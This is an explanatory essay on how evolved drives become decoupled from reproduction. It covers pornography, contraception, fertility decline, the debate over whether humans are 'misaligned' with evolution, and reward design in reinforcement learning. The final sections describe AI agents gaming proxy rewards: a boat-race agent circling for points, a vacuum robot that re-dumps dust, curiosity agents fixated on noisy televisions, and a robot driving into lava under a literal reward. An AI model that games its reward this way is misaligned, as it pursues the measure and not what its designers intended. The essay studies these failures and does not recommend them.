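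Prause (2022), in *Sex film viewing, but not hypersexual concerns, are associated with more sexual*, tested 125 pairs during 15 minutes of genital stroking. Participants who watched more sex films were more aroused before the session. If films had dulled their interest, one would expect the opposite. But all participants had practised this form of "orgasmic meditation" at least ten times, so they were unusually keen.

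None of this evidence is nearly as well controlled as Hall's food trial. The nearest equivalent is a 2012 experiment by Nathaniel Lambert and colleagues with 20 people. Some gave up pornography for three weeks, while the others, who kept watching, did a different exercise in self-control and felt less committed to their partners. Only a much larger trial would make this result convincing, and commitment is only distantly related to reproduction. Even a proven fall in sex would not necessarily mean fewer births, because many couples use contraception.

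De Win and colleagues have begun a project in Flanders that includes a representative survey and laboratory studies, and they expect to finish it in 2028. They suspect that why and how people watch pornography matters more than whether they watch it.

### Compulsive use and addiction

A stimulus can be supernormal without being addictive, and vice versa. A gull chick that pecks hard at a painted stick, for example, does not crave the stick when it is gone. Some researchers nevertheless use Tinbergen's idea to explain why certain people cannot stop watching pornography.

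The World Health Organization added compulsive sexual behaviour disorder to the ICD-11, its classification of diseases, in 2019. People with the disorder persistently fail to control intense sexual urges, usually for six months or more, and suffer marked distress or serious problems because of it. The diagnosis covers all kinds of sexual behaviour, though pornography use is thought to be especially common among the cases clinicians see. The WHO classifies it as an impulse control disorder, separately from addictions. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, has no equivalent. Prause objects that the WHO added the diagnosis without field testing.

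Researchers who favour the term "addiction" expect heavy users to develop tolerance, so that the same material affects them less, and to suffer withdrawal when they stop. A 2016 brain-imaging study, *Novelty, conditioning and attentional bias to sexual rewards*, offers some support for tolerance. When sexual images were repeated, activity in one brain region fell faster in people with compulsive sexual behaviour than in healthy volunteers. The result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and these people may have habituated quickly even before they became heavy users. A 2019 review, *Online Porn Addiction*, acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from small samples of heterosexual men tested only once.

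In a 2023 experiment, David Fernandez and colleagues asked 86 students who regularly used pornography to give it up for a week, while 90 others carried on as usual. The two groups did not differ significantly in withdrawal symptoms. However, most regular users are not compulsive users, and a week may be too short for symptoms to appear. *Aligning the “Manifesto for a European Research Network into Problematic Usage”* reports that members of online recovery communities describe large changes in personality after quitting, but people who quit and noticed nothing have less reason to post about it.

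Feeling addicted also depends on what people think of their own behaviour. Grubbs and colleagues surveyed 2,075 American internet users in 2019, and about 11 per cent of men and 3 per cent of women agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted to pornography. People who watched more were more likely to agree, but so were religious people and those who thought their own use was morally wrong, a conflict psychologists call moral incongruence. Someone who watches very little can therefore sincerely feel addicted, and the ICD-11 accordingly excludes distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval.

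Moral incongruence does not explain every case of self-reported pornography addiction. A person can disapprove of pornography and also be unable to stop watching it, and some people with no moral objection still lose sleep or jobs over it. But moral incongruence makes self-reported addiction a poor measure of how strongly pornography acts on the sexual drive, since two people with the same habit can disagree about whether they are addicted.

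## Contraception

Contraception keeps the partner that pornography leaves out. The sex is real and only conception is missing, which makes this a broken link.

In his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that people have no instinctive revulsion for condoms, and that the brain does not check whether sex could produce a child before making it pleasurable. Such a check would have done little for our ancestors. A single act of intercourse leads to conception only a few per cent of the time, so a couple could learn almost nothing from one failure to conceive. If pleasure had depended on conception, it would also have come only after the body could detect a pregnancy, which is too late to encourage the act.

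Unlike a diet drink, contraception leaves nearly all the usual signals in place, so a couple's bodies have little chance to learn that anything is missing.

### Status and sex in Quebec

If the sexual drive works as it did before contraception, it should still lead to the behaviour that used to produce children. In many pre-industrial societies, high-status men had more wives and children than other men. In industrial societies this link is weak, absent or reversed. In 1986 the American demographer Daniel Vining called its absence the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology.

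*Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (Pérusse, 1993) tested whether status still predicted mating even though it no longer predicted number of children. Pérusse surveyed 433 French-speaking Quebecers about their sex lives and estimated how many conceptions each man would have caused without contraception. A man's potential conceptions are the sum, over all his partners, of 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of conception from one act and k is the number of acts with that partner.

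Under this formula, sex with a new partner counts for more than repeated sex with the same partner, because a woman who is already pregnant cannot conceive again. If p is 3 per cent, a man scores 0.95 for having sex 100 times with one woman and 2.63 for having sex ten times with each of ten women.

Once Pérusse allowed for age, status had no correlation with the number of children the men had. But its correlation with potential conceptions was 0.16, and among unmarried men in their thirties it was 0.63. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would still have more children without contraception and monogamy.

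He also reported that status accounted for up to 62 per cent of the variation in potential conceptions. That figure presumably comes from a small subgroup, because a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, notes that some subgroups had only 8 or 14 people. Pérusse called his sample representative, but he had recruited it through acquaintances of students at two universities.

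Kanazawa repeated the test with a much better sample from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Men with higher incomes had slightly fewer children but reported more sexual partners and more frequent sex. The effect was small. Among 1,114 unmarried men, an extra standard deviation of income was associated with about 0.09 standard deviations more partners in the past five years. Women's income made no difference to their number of partners.

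So status probably still helps men find partners, though much less than Pérusse's headline figure suggests. Neither study can show how many children these men would have had without contraception, because both count each sexual encounter as if it would still have happened. Many people would surely have been more cautious if every encounter had carried a risk of pregnancy.

The link between status and children may also not have vanished as completely as Vining thought. Liu and Lummaa (2013) studied 3,791 Finnish men before and during their country's fertility decline and found that low status reduced a man's chance of marrying in both periods.

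### How many people use contraception

The United Nations estimated that 1.1 billion of the world's 1.9 billion women of reproductive age wanted to avoid or delay pregnancy in 2021. Of these, about 874 million used a modern method such as the pill, sterilisation or condoms, 92 million used a traditional one such as withdrawal, and 164 million used no contraception.

The sexual drive still produces many unplanned children. The UN's population fund estimated that 121 million pregnancies a year were unintended between 2015 and 2019, almost half of all pregnancies, and that about 61 per cent of the unintended pregnancies ended in abortion. In the United States, about 42 per cent of pregnancies in 2019 were unintended.

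The United Nations puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs roughly 2.1 to replace itself without migration. Fertility is below this level in 131 of the 237 countries and areas that the UN tracks. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) reports that these 131 contain about 68 per cent of the world's people. The US rate has fallen to a record low of 1.6, according to Chamie's *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (2026).

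The official figure for world fertility may be too high. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that world fertility had already fallen below replacement (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). They think some African countries may overestimate their births. But their estimate is only a few hundredths of a child per woman below replacement, which is within the margin of error, so they would not insist on the exact year.

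### Fertility fell before modern contraception

Fertility in France and in England and Wales fell decades before the pill went on sale in 1960. French women had about four and a half children each around 1800 and fewer than three by 1900. In England and Wales, fertility fell from nearly five children per woman in the 1870s to below two by the early 1930s. This timing contradicts the simplest account, which is that people used to have children because they liked sex, and fertility fell when contraception separated the two.

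Historians think these couples relied mainly on withdrawal and abstinence, though rubber condoms were available for part of the period. Withdrawal requires a man to act against his sexual drive when it is strongest, so a couple who manage it for twenty years must want a small family very much.

People also limited their families long before the French did. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, cites anthropologists' reports of infanticide among South American foragers. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. A newborn dies without care, so a desire for sex was never enough to leave descendants, and parents also had to want to keep the child.

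This is a good objection to the idea that sex alone used to drive reproduction, but it is weaker evidence that modern family sizes are nothing new. Foraging women typically had five or six children, and roughly half of those children reached adulthood. A modern couple with one child is well below that.

Experiments with free contraception have given mixed results. In 1977, health workers in Matlab, a district of Bangladesh, began taking contraceptives to women's homes in about half of 141 villages. Within five years, fertility in these villages was about 15 per cent lower than in the others, and the gap lasted until at least 1996. But when Pascaline Dupas and colleagues ran a trial with 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso, three years of free contraception did not reduce births.

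The difference is probably due to how many children people wanted. Contraception makes it much easier to have a small family but has little effect on people who want a large one. The separation of sex from reproduction is therefore at most a necessary part of the explanation, and the larger puzzle is why people came to want so few children when they were richer than ever.

### Why people want fewer children

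One answer is that children have become expensive. On a farm, a ten-year-old could herd animals or mind younger children, but today most children that age are in school and may depend on their parents for another decade or more. Parents also lose earnings while they look after a child, and women with well-paid jobs lose the most.

This helps explain why rich people do not simply have more children. Lawson and Mace (2010) found that British mothers with little money or education felt the greatest economic cost in going from one child to two, but wealthier and better-educated mothers felt it most for each further child. In a 2025 survey of 14 countries for the UN's population fund, 39 per cent of people said money had limited or would limit the size of their families.

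But the cost of a child depends on what parents think a child needs. Almost any family in a rich country could feed and clothe six children, but most choose to have two and give them separate bedrooms, music lessons and a university education. The American anthropologist Hillard Kaplan has tried to explain this choice with an evolved drive for status. Until recently, wealthy and respected people were more likely to have children who survived and married, so selection favoured people who sought wealth and respect even when that meant having fewer children. In a modern economy, parents can invest almost without limit in a child's status, though nearly every child survives with or without that investment.

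If Kaplan is right, status is no longer a good proxy for reproductive success. This is a second way that following an innate drive has stopped leading to more descendants, separate from contraception. Parents may well get what they want, such as a daughter who becomes a doctor, but not the additional grandchildren that used to come with success.

In a third, cultural account, people copy the family sizes they see around them, so small families spread as a fashion or a norm does. Demographers at Princeton who mapped the European fertility decline found that it often followed the boundaries of language and religion more closely than those of income. In Belgium, for example, fertility fell earlier in French-speaking villages than in Flemish ones nearby.

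Television provides a cleaner test because a signal reaches some places before others. Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues studied the spread of the Brazilian network Globo, whose soap operas showed very small families. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72 per cent had no children. After Globo reached an area, women became about 5 per cent less likely to give birth in a given year. The drive to learn from other people apparently also responds to soap opera characters.

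Copying accounts better for how small families spread than for why people copied small families, since they could just as easily have copied large ones. The accounts fit together reasonably well if high costs and competition for status first lead some people to choose small families, and others then copy them.

### Four generations in Sweden

Having fewer children might still raise fitness in the long run. If two well-educated children give their parents more great-grandchildren than six poor ones would, small families are not a misfire. Biologists have built several mathematical models in which this happens.

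Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the idea in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, using data on 13,672 people born at Uppsala's university hospital between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to trace nearly all of these people's descendants up to 2009.

Small families did help children succeed. People who grew up with at least six siblings had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than people from families of one or two children, and were much less likely to go to university. The advantage was greatest when the parents were already well off, and traces of it remained in the parents' great-grandchildren.

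The researchers then compared this with the estimated fitness of each original member of the study. For each living descendant, they estimated how many more children the descendant would have and multiplied that number by the share of genes inherited from the original member, which is a half for a child and a quarter for a grandchild. They then added up the results for all of that member's descendants.

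People with more children had higher estimated fitness, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of 0.84. Even in the largest families, there was no sign that another child reduced the number of later descendants. The average person in the study had 1.7 children, so nearly everyone had far fewer children than would have maximized their descendants.

Sons of well-off families had slightly more children on average because they were less likely to remain childless. This advantage had disappeared by the next generation, and the generation after that had fewer children by 2009, mainly because its members were younger and started their families later.

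These results fit Kaplan's account and count strongly against the idea that small families leave more descendants in the long run. However, the data are observational and come from one part of one country with a generous welfare state. People with large families may have been healthier or fonder of children, and passed this on. But such differences would have to be very large to hide a real advantage of small families, since the data show no sign of one.

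### Whether selection will raise fertility again

If people with more children leave more descendants, and children tend to take after their parents, anything that makes people want large families should spread. Suppose that of 100 women, 20 have no children, 20 have one, 40 have two and 20 have three. They average 1.6 children. But the childless women have no children to take after them, and the women with three have 60 of the 160 children, so the average child grows up in a family with 2.25 children.

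If children inherit a fifth of the 0.65 gap between 2.25 and 1.6, through their genes or their upbringing, the next generation will average 1.73 children, an increase of 0.13. At that rate, fertility would pass replacement after about four generations, or more than a century.

Jason Collins and Lionel Page added this effect to the UN's forecasting model in 2019. The UN assumed that fertility in countries where it had already fallen would settle around a long-term average. When Collins and Page made fertility partly heritable, projected fertility rose again in those countries, and they concluded that world population was unlikely to stabilise in the foreseeable future. Oskar Burger and John DeLong had similarly argued in 2016 that demographers had little reason to treat low fertility as permanent, because it depends partly on genes and partly on social and ecological conditions that could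 change.

Culture could bring about the same recovery or prevent it. In 2014, Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled fertility as part of a lifestyle that children pick up from their parents and other people. In their model, with a fixed set of lifestyles, those with large families gradually took over and fertility rose. When new lifestyles with small families kept appearing quickly enough, fertility could stay low indefinitely.

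Both outcomes have occurred. The Amish, a religious community in North America, have large families and keep most of their children in the faith. They have grown from about 5,000 people in 1920 to over 400,000. Hutterite families have shrunk to roughly half their former size.

In the Swedish data, the number of children people had was only weakly related to the number their parents had. People from families with seven or more children had 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families with one or two, a difference that could be due to chance. Kolk and his colleagues cite evidence that the relationship has grown stronger since then. But even a strong relationship may not last, because a gene that leads to larger families in one society can have little effect in another. In 2017 Felix Tropf and colleagues found that the genes associated with family size differed considerably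 between countries and generations.

Selection is probably pushing fertility upward, but only weakly, and culture changes much faster. The United Nations (2024) expects the world population to grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then begin to fall. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the peak at 2056.

Fertility could recover without restoring the link between sex and conception. When contraception is reliable, stronger sexual desire leads to few additional descendants, so selection would more strongly favor people who want children for their own sake or who dislike using contraception.

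### Whether humans have failed at fitness

People who worry about AI often cite contraception because it seems to show that evolution selected for one thing and produced creatures that pursue another. Several writers have replied that humans have done extremely well by evolution's standard.

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, measures success by the number of copies of human genes. He writes that by this measure humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. The figure is about right if we compare the 8.2 billion people with the chimpanzee population of at most a few hundred thousand. Cannell argues that if human brains had pursued goals that clashed badly with fitness, technology should have made our numbers collapse, but they have exploded instead.

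The main reply is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes in the same population, even if the whole population shrinks as a result. Sotala's essay has a textbook example, although he uses it for a different purpose. In a population of bushes that produce a lot of fruit, a bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water. Selection therefore favours the trunk at every step, and trees replace the bushes. The trees then shade one another and spend energy on trunks, so each produces less fruit than the bushes did.

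A critic writing as TekhneMakre debated this with Cannell in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre argued that the relevant comparison is between what people do and what they could do. Few men show much interest in donating sperm, though it is an easy way to have many children, and many couples who could raise another child deliberately avoid it. Cannell replied that in most species many individuals leave no offspring, and that evolution works by trying many variants and keeping the successful ones. It makes no difference to his argument whether someone dies early or chooses to have no children.

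Contraceptive use bears on whether people are trying to maximise their fitness. A salmon eaten by a bear on its way upstream was still trying to reach the spawning ground, whereas a couple who use contraception for thirty years are pursuing other goals. Population size is poor evidence about what people want, because food and power are useful for nearly any goal, and people would have invented the plough even if they cared nothing for descendants.

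Grace (2023), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, defends humanity by suggesting that natural selection, in its widest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks as well as genes. She accepts that this may not be the usual definition. Humans may one day spread to other galaxies, and she finds it striking that crude urges could have brought them anywhere near this.

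One commenter objected that this was group selection under another name, since selection will readily favour individuals that drive their own group to extinction. Others pointed out that spreading through space would help with almost any goal. Grace's definition also makes failure very hard to identify. If a rock at the bottom of a mountain counts as a success, so would nearly anything humans might become, and we cannot use the definition to judge whether the sexual drive still does what it was selected to do.

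Sotala himself goes further and denies that evolution ever selected for fitness. He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths and lets all of the palest kind breed, but only some of the others. Each copy of the gene for paleness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, compared with 32.5 for each copy of the gene for darkness. These figures are the fitness of the two genes, but the breeder was selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strong that selection was. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) similarly concludes that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four common definitions, and that the theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness.

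On this view, selection gave people desires for sex, children and other things, and people still pursue all of them. How they weigh these desires depends on their circumstances, as it did among foragers. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any.

A commenter replied that nature does not choose colours as a breeder does. Birds eat whichever moths they can see, so dark moths survive and reproduce more on sooty trees, and pale moths do so on clean trees. Because the favoured colour changes but the reason it is favoured does not, it seems reasonable to say that selection was for survival and reproduction all along.

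Sotala responded by accepting the weaker claim that a behaviour can persist after its consequences have changed, whatever first led to it. He rejected the stronger claim that people now behave in a way completely at odds with what selection favoured. Contraception supports only the weaker claim, because most people still want children and look after them devotedly, although they have far fewer than they could.

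However, parents do not seem to love their children for their genes. Adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children somehow exchanged their genomes for silicon. Soares also asks whether anyone would agree, as a true fitness maximiser gladly would, to die and be replaced by something that spread their genes as efficiently as possible.

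Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything, and TekhneMakre came to a similar view during the debate with Cannell. TekhneMakre stopped describing people as misaligned with evolution, since the word suggests that evolution has goals, and proposed "selection-misalignment" for cases in which a process selects for one thing and produces a creature that pursues another. The term fits contraception well because it does not require judging whether humanity has succeeded or failed.

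The two still disagreed about the future. TekhneMakre expected people to move further from fitness as they gained more control over their lives, and counted people's stated intentions as evidence. Cannell answered that only the historical record should count, and that forecasting a decline assumes the conclusion. But births have already begun to decline, and the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that the world's population will peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

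## Artificial agents with hand-written rewards

An engineer who builds an artificial agent can choose its goal directly, but must define that goal in terms of something the agent can measure. Someone who wants a clean floor might reward a robot vacuum cleaner for each gram of dust it collects. The robot could then get more reward by emptying its dust onto the floor and collecting it again. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions this textbook example and a real one from 2016, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game circled on the spot to collect points instead of finishing the race.

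Designers also use proxies because success can be too rare to learn from. If a robot gets a reward only at the exit of a maze, it may wander indefinitely without getting one. Rewarding signs of progress helps it learn, but someone has to think of new signs for every new task.

### How reward works

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. Over many attempts, the agent learns to act in ways that increase its total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts as about 0.37.

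One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward, γ is the multiplier of 0.99, s′ is the new state, b ranges over the actions available in that state, and α sets how far the estimate moves. Each estimate includes the best estimate for the next state, so value spreads backwards from a reward to the steps that led to it, and an agent that keeps finding food behind a door will come to value the door.

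A hand-written reward function resembles an inborn drive because it stays fixed while the agent's behaviour changes. LeCun's intrinsic cost would have the same role, except that the agent would minimise it rather than maximise it.

### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that rewarding an agent for success is not always the best way to make it succeed. They defined the best reward function as the r that maximises E[F(h)]. Here h is the history of one agent that learns in a randomly chosen environment with r as its only reward, F(h) is the fitness it achieves, and E is the average over many such lives.

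In one experiment, agents lived for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating raised an agent's fitness by one point, and the agent was hungry again one step later. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10 per cent at each step. The locations of the food and water varied from life to life, so each agent had to learn where to go.

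The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. These were the best values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many reward functions beat the best one that depended on fitness alone, and all of them penalised thirst in hungry agents. An agent rewarded only for eating has to discover that a drink now makes a meal possible several steps later. Q-learning would get there eventually, but a penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile straight away. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. The best was 0.04, the gap between the two values in the top row, and only a narrow range around it worked well. When quenching thirst was too rewarding, agents kept drinking and ate too little. (The high reward for being fed but thirsty probably means little, because agents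 were so rarely fed.)

In another experiment, an agent had to open one of two boxes and eat the food inside at once, before it escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, and began eating efficiently as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes gave them access to food.

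During the first half of such a life, opening boxes would have looked like a misfire. It proved useful because the researchers had chosen the reward by testing it on whole lives, in which food came later. This was possible because the worlds were tiny, and nobody can test 54,000 drives on a household robot. Still, the experiments give a good reason to reward a limited agent for things other than its real goal.

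### A reward for curiosity

Opening boxes is a specialised form of curiosity. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested a general form in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games. Their agent had a model that predicted what it would observe next, and it earned more reward the worse the prediction was:

reward = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

Here x is the present observation, a is the action, x′ is the next observation, and φ turns an observation into a set of features. The model assigned probability p to the features that then appeared, so an event to which it gave a low probability earns a large reward. In practice, the researchers used the squared distance between the predicted features and the real ones. As the model keeps learning, familiar places become predictable and stop earning rewards, so the agent moves on.

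Curious agents that never received the score outscored random play in at least 70 per cent of the Atari games, and one found 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. They learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start, which their models could already predict. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually grew so long that the emulator broke. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits games because people design games to keep showing players something new.

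### The noisy television

The researchers then built an environment to expose a weakness in the reward, starting with a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned one point for reaching the goal. Agents never found the goal without curiosity, but typically learned to reach it every time when curiosity was added to the reward.

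Next, the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, because the agent could now produce surprises without going anywhere. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran for long enough.

If the television has 32 equally likely channels, even a perfect model can give each one a probability of only 1/32. With logarithms to base 2, the agent therefore earns a reward of 5 for every press, however often it has pressed before. It earns 1 for a view down a corridor that the model predicts with 50 per cent probability, and about 0.01 once that probability reaches 99 per cent.

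Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, proved a general version of this for a model that updates its beliefs ideally:

E[reward] = I(s; θ | h) + H(s | h, θ)

Here s is the new state, h is the history so far, and θ is the facts that govern how the environment behaves. I is the information that s provides about those facts, and H is the randomness that would remain even if the agent had learned them all. A designer wants to reward I, but the formula also rewards H, which doesn't shrink as the agent learns.

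Prediction error is therefore a good proxy for learning only where there is little randomness. The television is a case of substitution, since it supplies surprise with nothing to learn. Burda and colleagues add that prediction error can also be a poor proxy in a world without randomness, if the model is too simple to predict that world or the agent cannot observe enough of it.

### Repairs to the curiosity reward

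In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for prediction error. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem with noise quickly became apparent. His solution, also from 1991, was to reward the decrease in error as the agent's model learns. Static never becomes more predictable, so it should earn no reward.

A fix for one source of noise may not work for another. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish noise already in the surroundings, such as a television left on, from noise that the agent triggers, as with a remote control. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues measured prediction error only on features that help identify the action the agent has just taken. This should filter out a television left on, because the agent's actions don't affect the picture. The filter fails once the agent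 has a remote control, and Pathak's method was one of those that the television slowed down in Burda's maze.

Hou and colleagues compared several repairs in a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers.

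| Method | What earns reward | Bins reached without noise | Bins reached with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics features (2017) | Error on features linked to the agent's own actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation (2018) | Error in copying the output of a fixed, random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement (2019) | Differences between the predictions of several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
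| Aleatoric mapping (2021) | Error minus an estimate of the noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Learning progress monitoring (2025) | Fall in expected error after training | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Hou and colleagues' own method, learning progress monitoring, returns to Schmidhuber's idea. A second network estimates how large the model's error would have been before its latest round of training, and the reward is this estimate minus the current error. Its performance fell least when noise was added. However, its lead over the disagreement method with noise was small compared with the variation between its five runs, and the disagreement method explored more when there was no noise.

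In a three-dimensional maze, agents using learning progress monitoring reached more places than agents using rival methods, both when a wall showed static and when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. In a simple test with images of digits, its rewards also fell to zero sooner, after about 150 steps compared with about 400 for aleatoric mapping.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) instead subtract the error that will remain however long the model trains. They tested this on a grid of 900 cells, each displaying 200 black or white pixels. Cells in one half kept the same pattern, and cells in the other half displayed a new random pattern at every visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is halfway between black and white, which is always wrong by 0.5. The error for a random cell therefore levels off at √(200 × 0.5²), or about 7.07. If the agent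 subtracts 7.07 from its error there, almost no reward remains to attract it.

The agent does not have this number in advance, so another network estimates it from the errors that remain after each update. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured how well the agents' models predicted the learnable half of the grid. Agents with the new reward had an average error of 1.86, and agents that moved at random had 2.35. Agents rewarded for raw prediction error did much worse than the random ones, at 7.11. Schmidhuber's repair also did worse, at 2.94, when it relied on the improvement from a single update.

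Random network distillation had an error of 2.22 when it received the cell's coordinates and 6.84 when it received the pixels. The grid tested only noise in the surroundings, since no action could switch the noise on. Nobody has yet shown that the new reward works in a more complicated environment.

Other agents seem to resist noise without estimating it. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that uses learned representations of how states are related in time and that covered all of a 256-by-256 grid despite a noisy region. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), researchers added a random number to the observations in one room of a four-room maze. Agents using random network distillation spent two to four times as long in that room as goal-conditioned agents, which learn to reach a given goal.

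The distracted agents nevertheless scored much higher on coverage (0.91 compared with 0.36) because this measure, which had the same flaw as the reward, counted each random number in the noisy room as a new state. The researchers recognised that these states were uninformative, but anyone who looked only at coverage would have picked the wrong method.

There may be no perfect fix that is also easy to compute. Elmoznino and colleagues studied rewards based on the predictions of a sequence model, which can adapt to new data without retraining. They proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of these predictions measures information gain correctly in every environment. Some of these rewards do approach information gain over long runs in problems where the result of an action does not depend on the current state, as when a scientist chooses a series of separate experiments.

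### An environment that adapts to the agent

Researchers put the television in the maze to cause trouble, but *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) simulates how something similar could arise without anyone intending it. Lehman's agent lives in a grid and has five needs, taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow: physical needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. It always attends to its most basic unmet need.

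Each cell that meets a need has a salience, which is how strongly it attracts the agent, and a replenishment rate, which is how quickly it satisfies the need. The agent remembers the cells it has found and returns to the most salient one. In what Lehman calls a supportive environment, salience is proportional to replenishment, so the cells that attract the agent most also satisfy the need fastest.

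Lehman then added cells that were more salient but satisfied the need for belonging more slowly, to represent things like social media feeds. The agent preferred these cells and had to stay at them longer, which left less time for esteem and self-actualisation. In 40 runs, agents met significantly fewer needs on average than in the supportive environment, and they did worse the more slowly the new cells satisfied belonging.

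This result follows almost directly from the rules, since the agent cannot learn to avoid a disappointing cell. Lehman's next simulation began with the supportive environment and let a computer search adjust the number, salience and replenishment rate of the belonging cells. When the search maximised engagement (the time agents spent on meeting their needs), engagement and the number of needs met rose together at first. They then diverged, and the search filled the grid with cells that were very attractive but barely satisfying. When the search maximised the number of needs met instead, the cells became both attractive and satisfying.

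A company that checked its customers' wellbeing only early in such a search would have found nothing wrong. Unlike Lehman's agent, people can notice that something leaves them dissatisfied and stop using it, so the simulation cannot show how far the same process would go in the real world.

### The robot and the lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider what an agent should do when it meets something its designer never imagined. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot called Rob. She wants Rob to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible, and she expects only grass and dirt. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so if Rob encounters lava and the shortest route crosses it, Rob drives in.

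Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants, but only within its design range. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward the better it works, by her own true standards, in the environment she had in mind:

P(w | t, M) ∝ exp(β E[t · φ(ξ)])

Here w is the list of weights Alice wrote, one for each type of terrain, t is the list that would express what she really wants, and M is the training environment. ξ is a route Rob would take in M if he followed w, and φ(ξ) is the amount of each terrain it crosses. The product t · φ(ξ) is therefore the true value of the route, and E averages it over the routes Rob might take. A larger β means Alice is better at writing rewards.

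Rob has w and needs to estimate t, so he applies Bayes' rule:

P(t | w, M) ∝ P(w | t, M) P(t)

P(t) is how plausible each set of true weights was before Rob received Alice's reward.

Suppose that in training Rob's route crosses eight squares of dirt and one of grass. Two possible true rewards both give −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, but one gives 0 for lava and the other −100. The route scores −11 under both, and every other training route also scores the same under both because none crosses lava. Alice's reward is therefore equally good evidence for either one, just as selection cannot favor either of two kinds of gull chick that differ only in how they respond to bills redder than any in the colony.

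Later, Rob must choose between a short route, with three squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour over nine squares of dirt. If he follows Alice's reward literally, lava scores zero, so the short route totals −3 and the detour −9, and he takes the short route. If he instead assumes the worst plausible score for lava, −100 per square, the short route totals −203 and the detour still totals −9, so he takes the detour.

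The researchers tested this on grid maps that had no lava in training and 5 per cent lava afterwards. When the robot had a feature that identified lava, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. The method also helped when the robot had two sets of sensors that had always agreed in training. On the new maps, one set registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass, and the robot went to the real target, which both sets registered as the target.

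In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw numbers for each square. The method still worked well when Alice's reward used these numbers directly. Both the method and the robot that followed her reward literally did worse when her reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as the target before the robot could be cautious.

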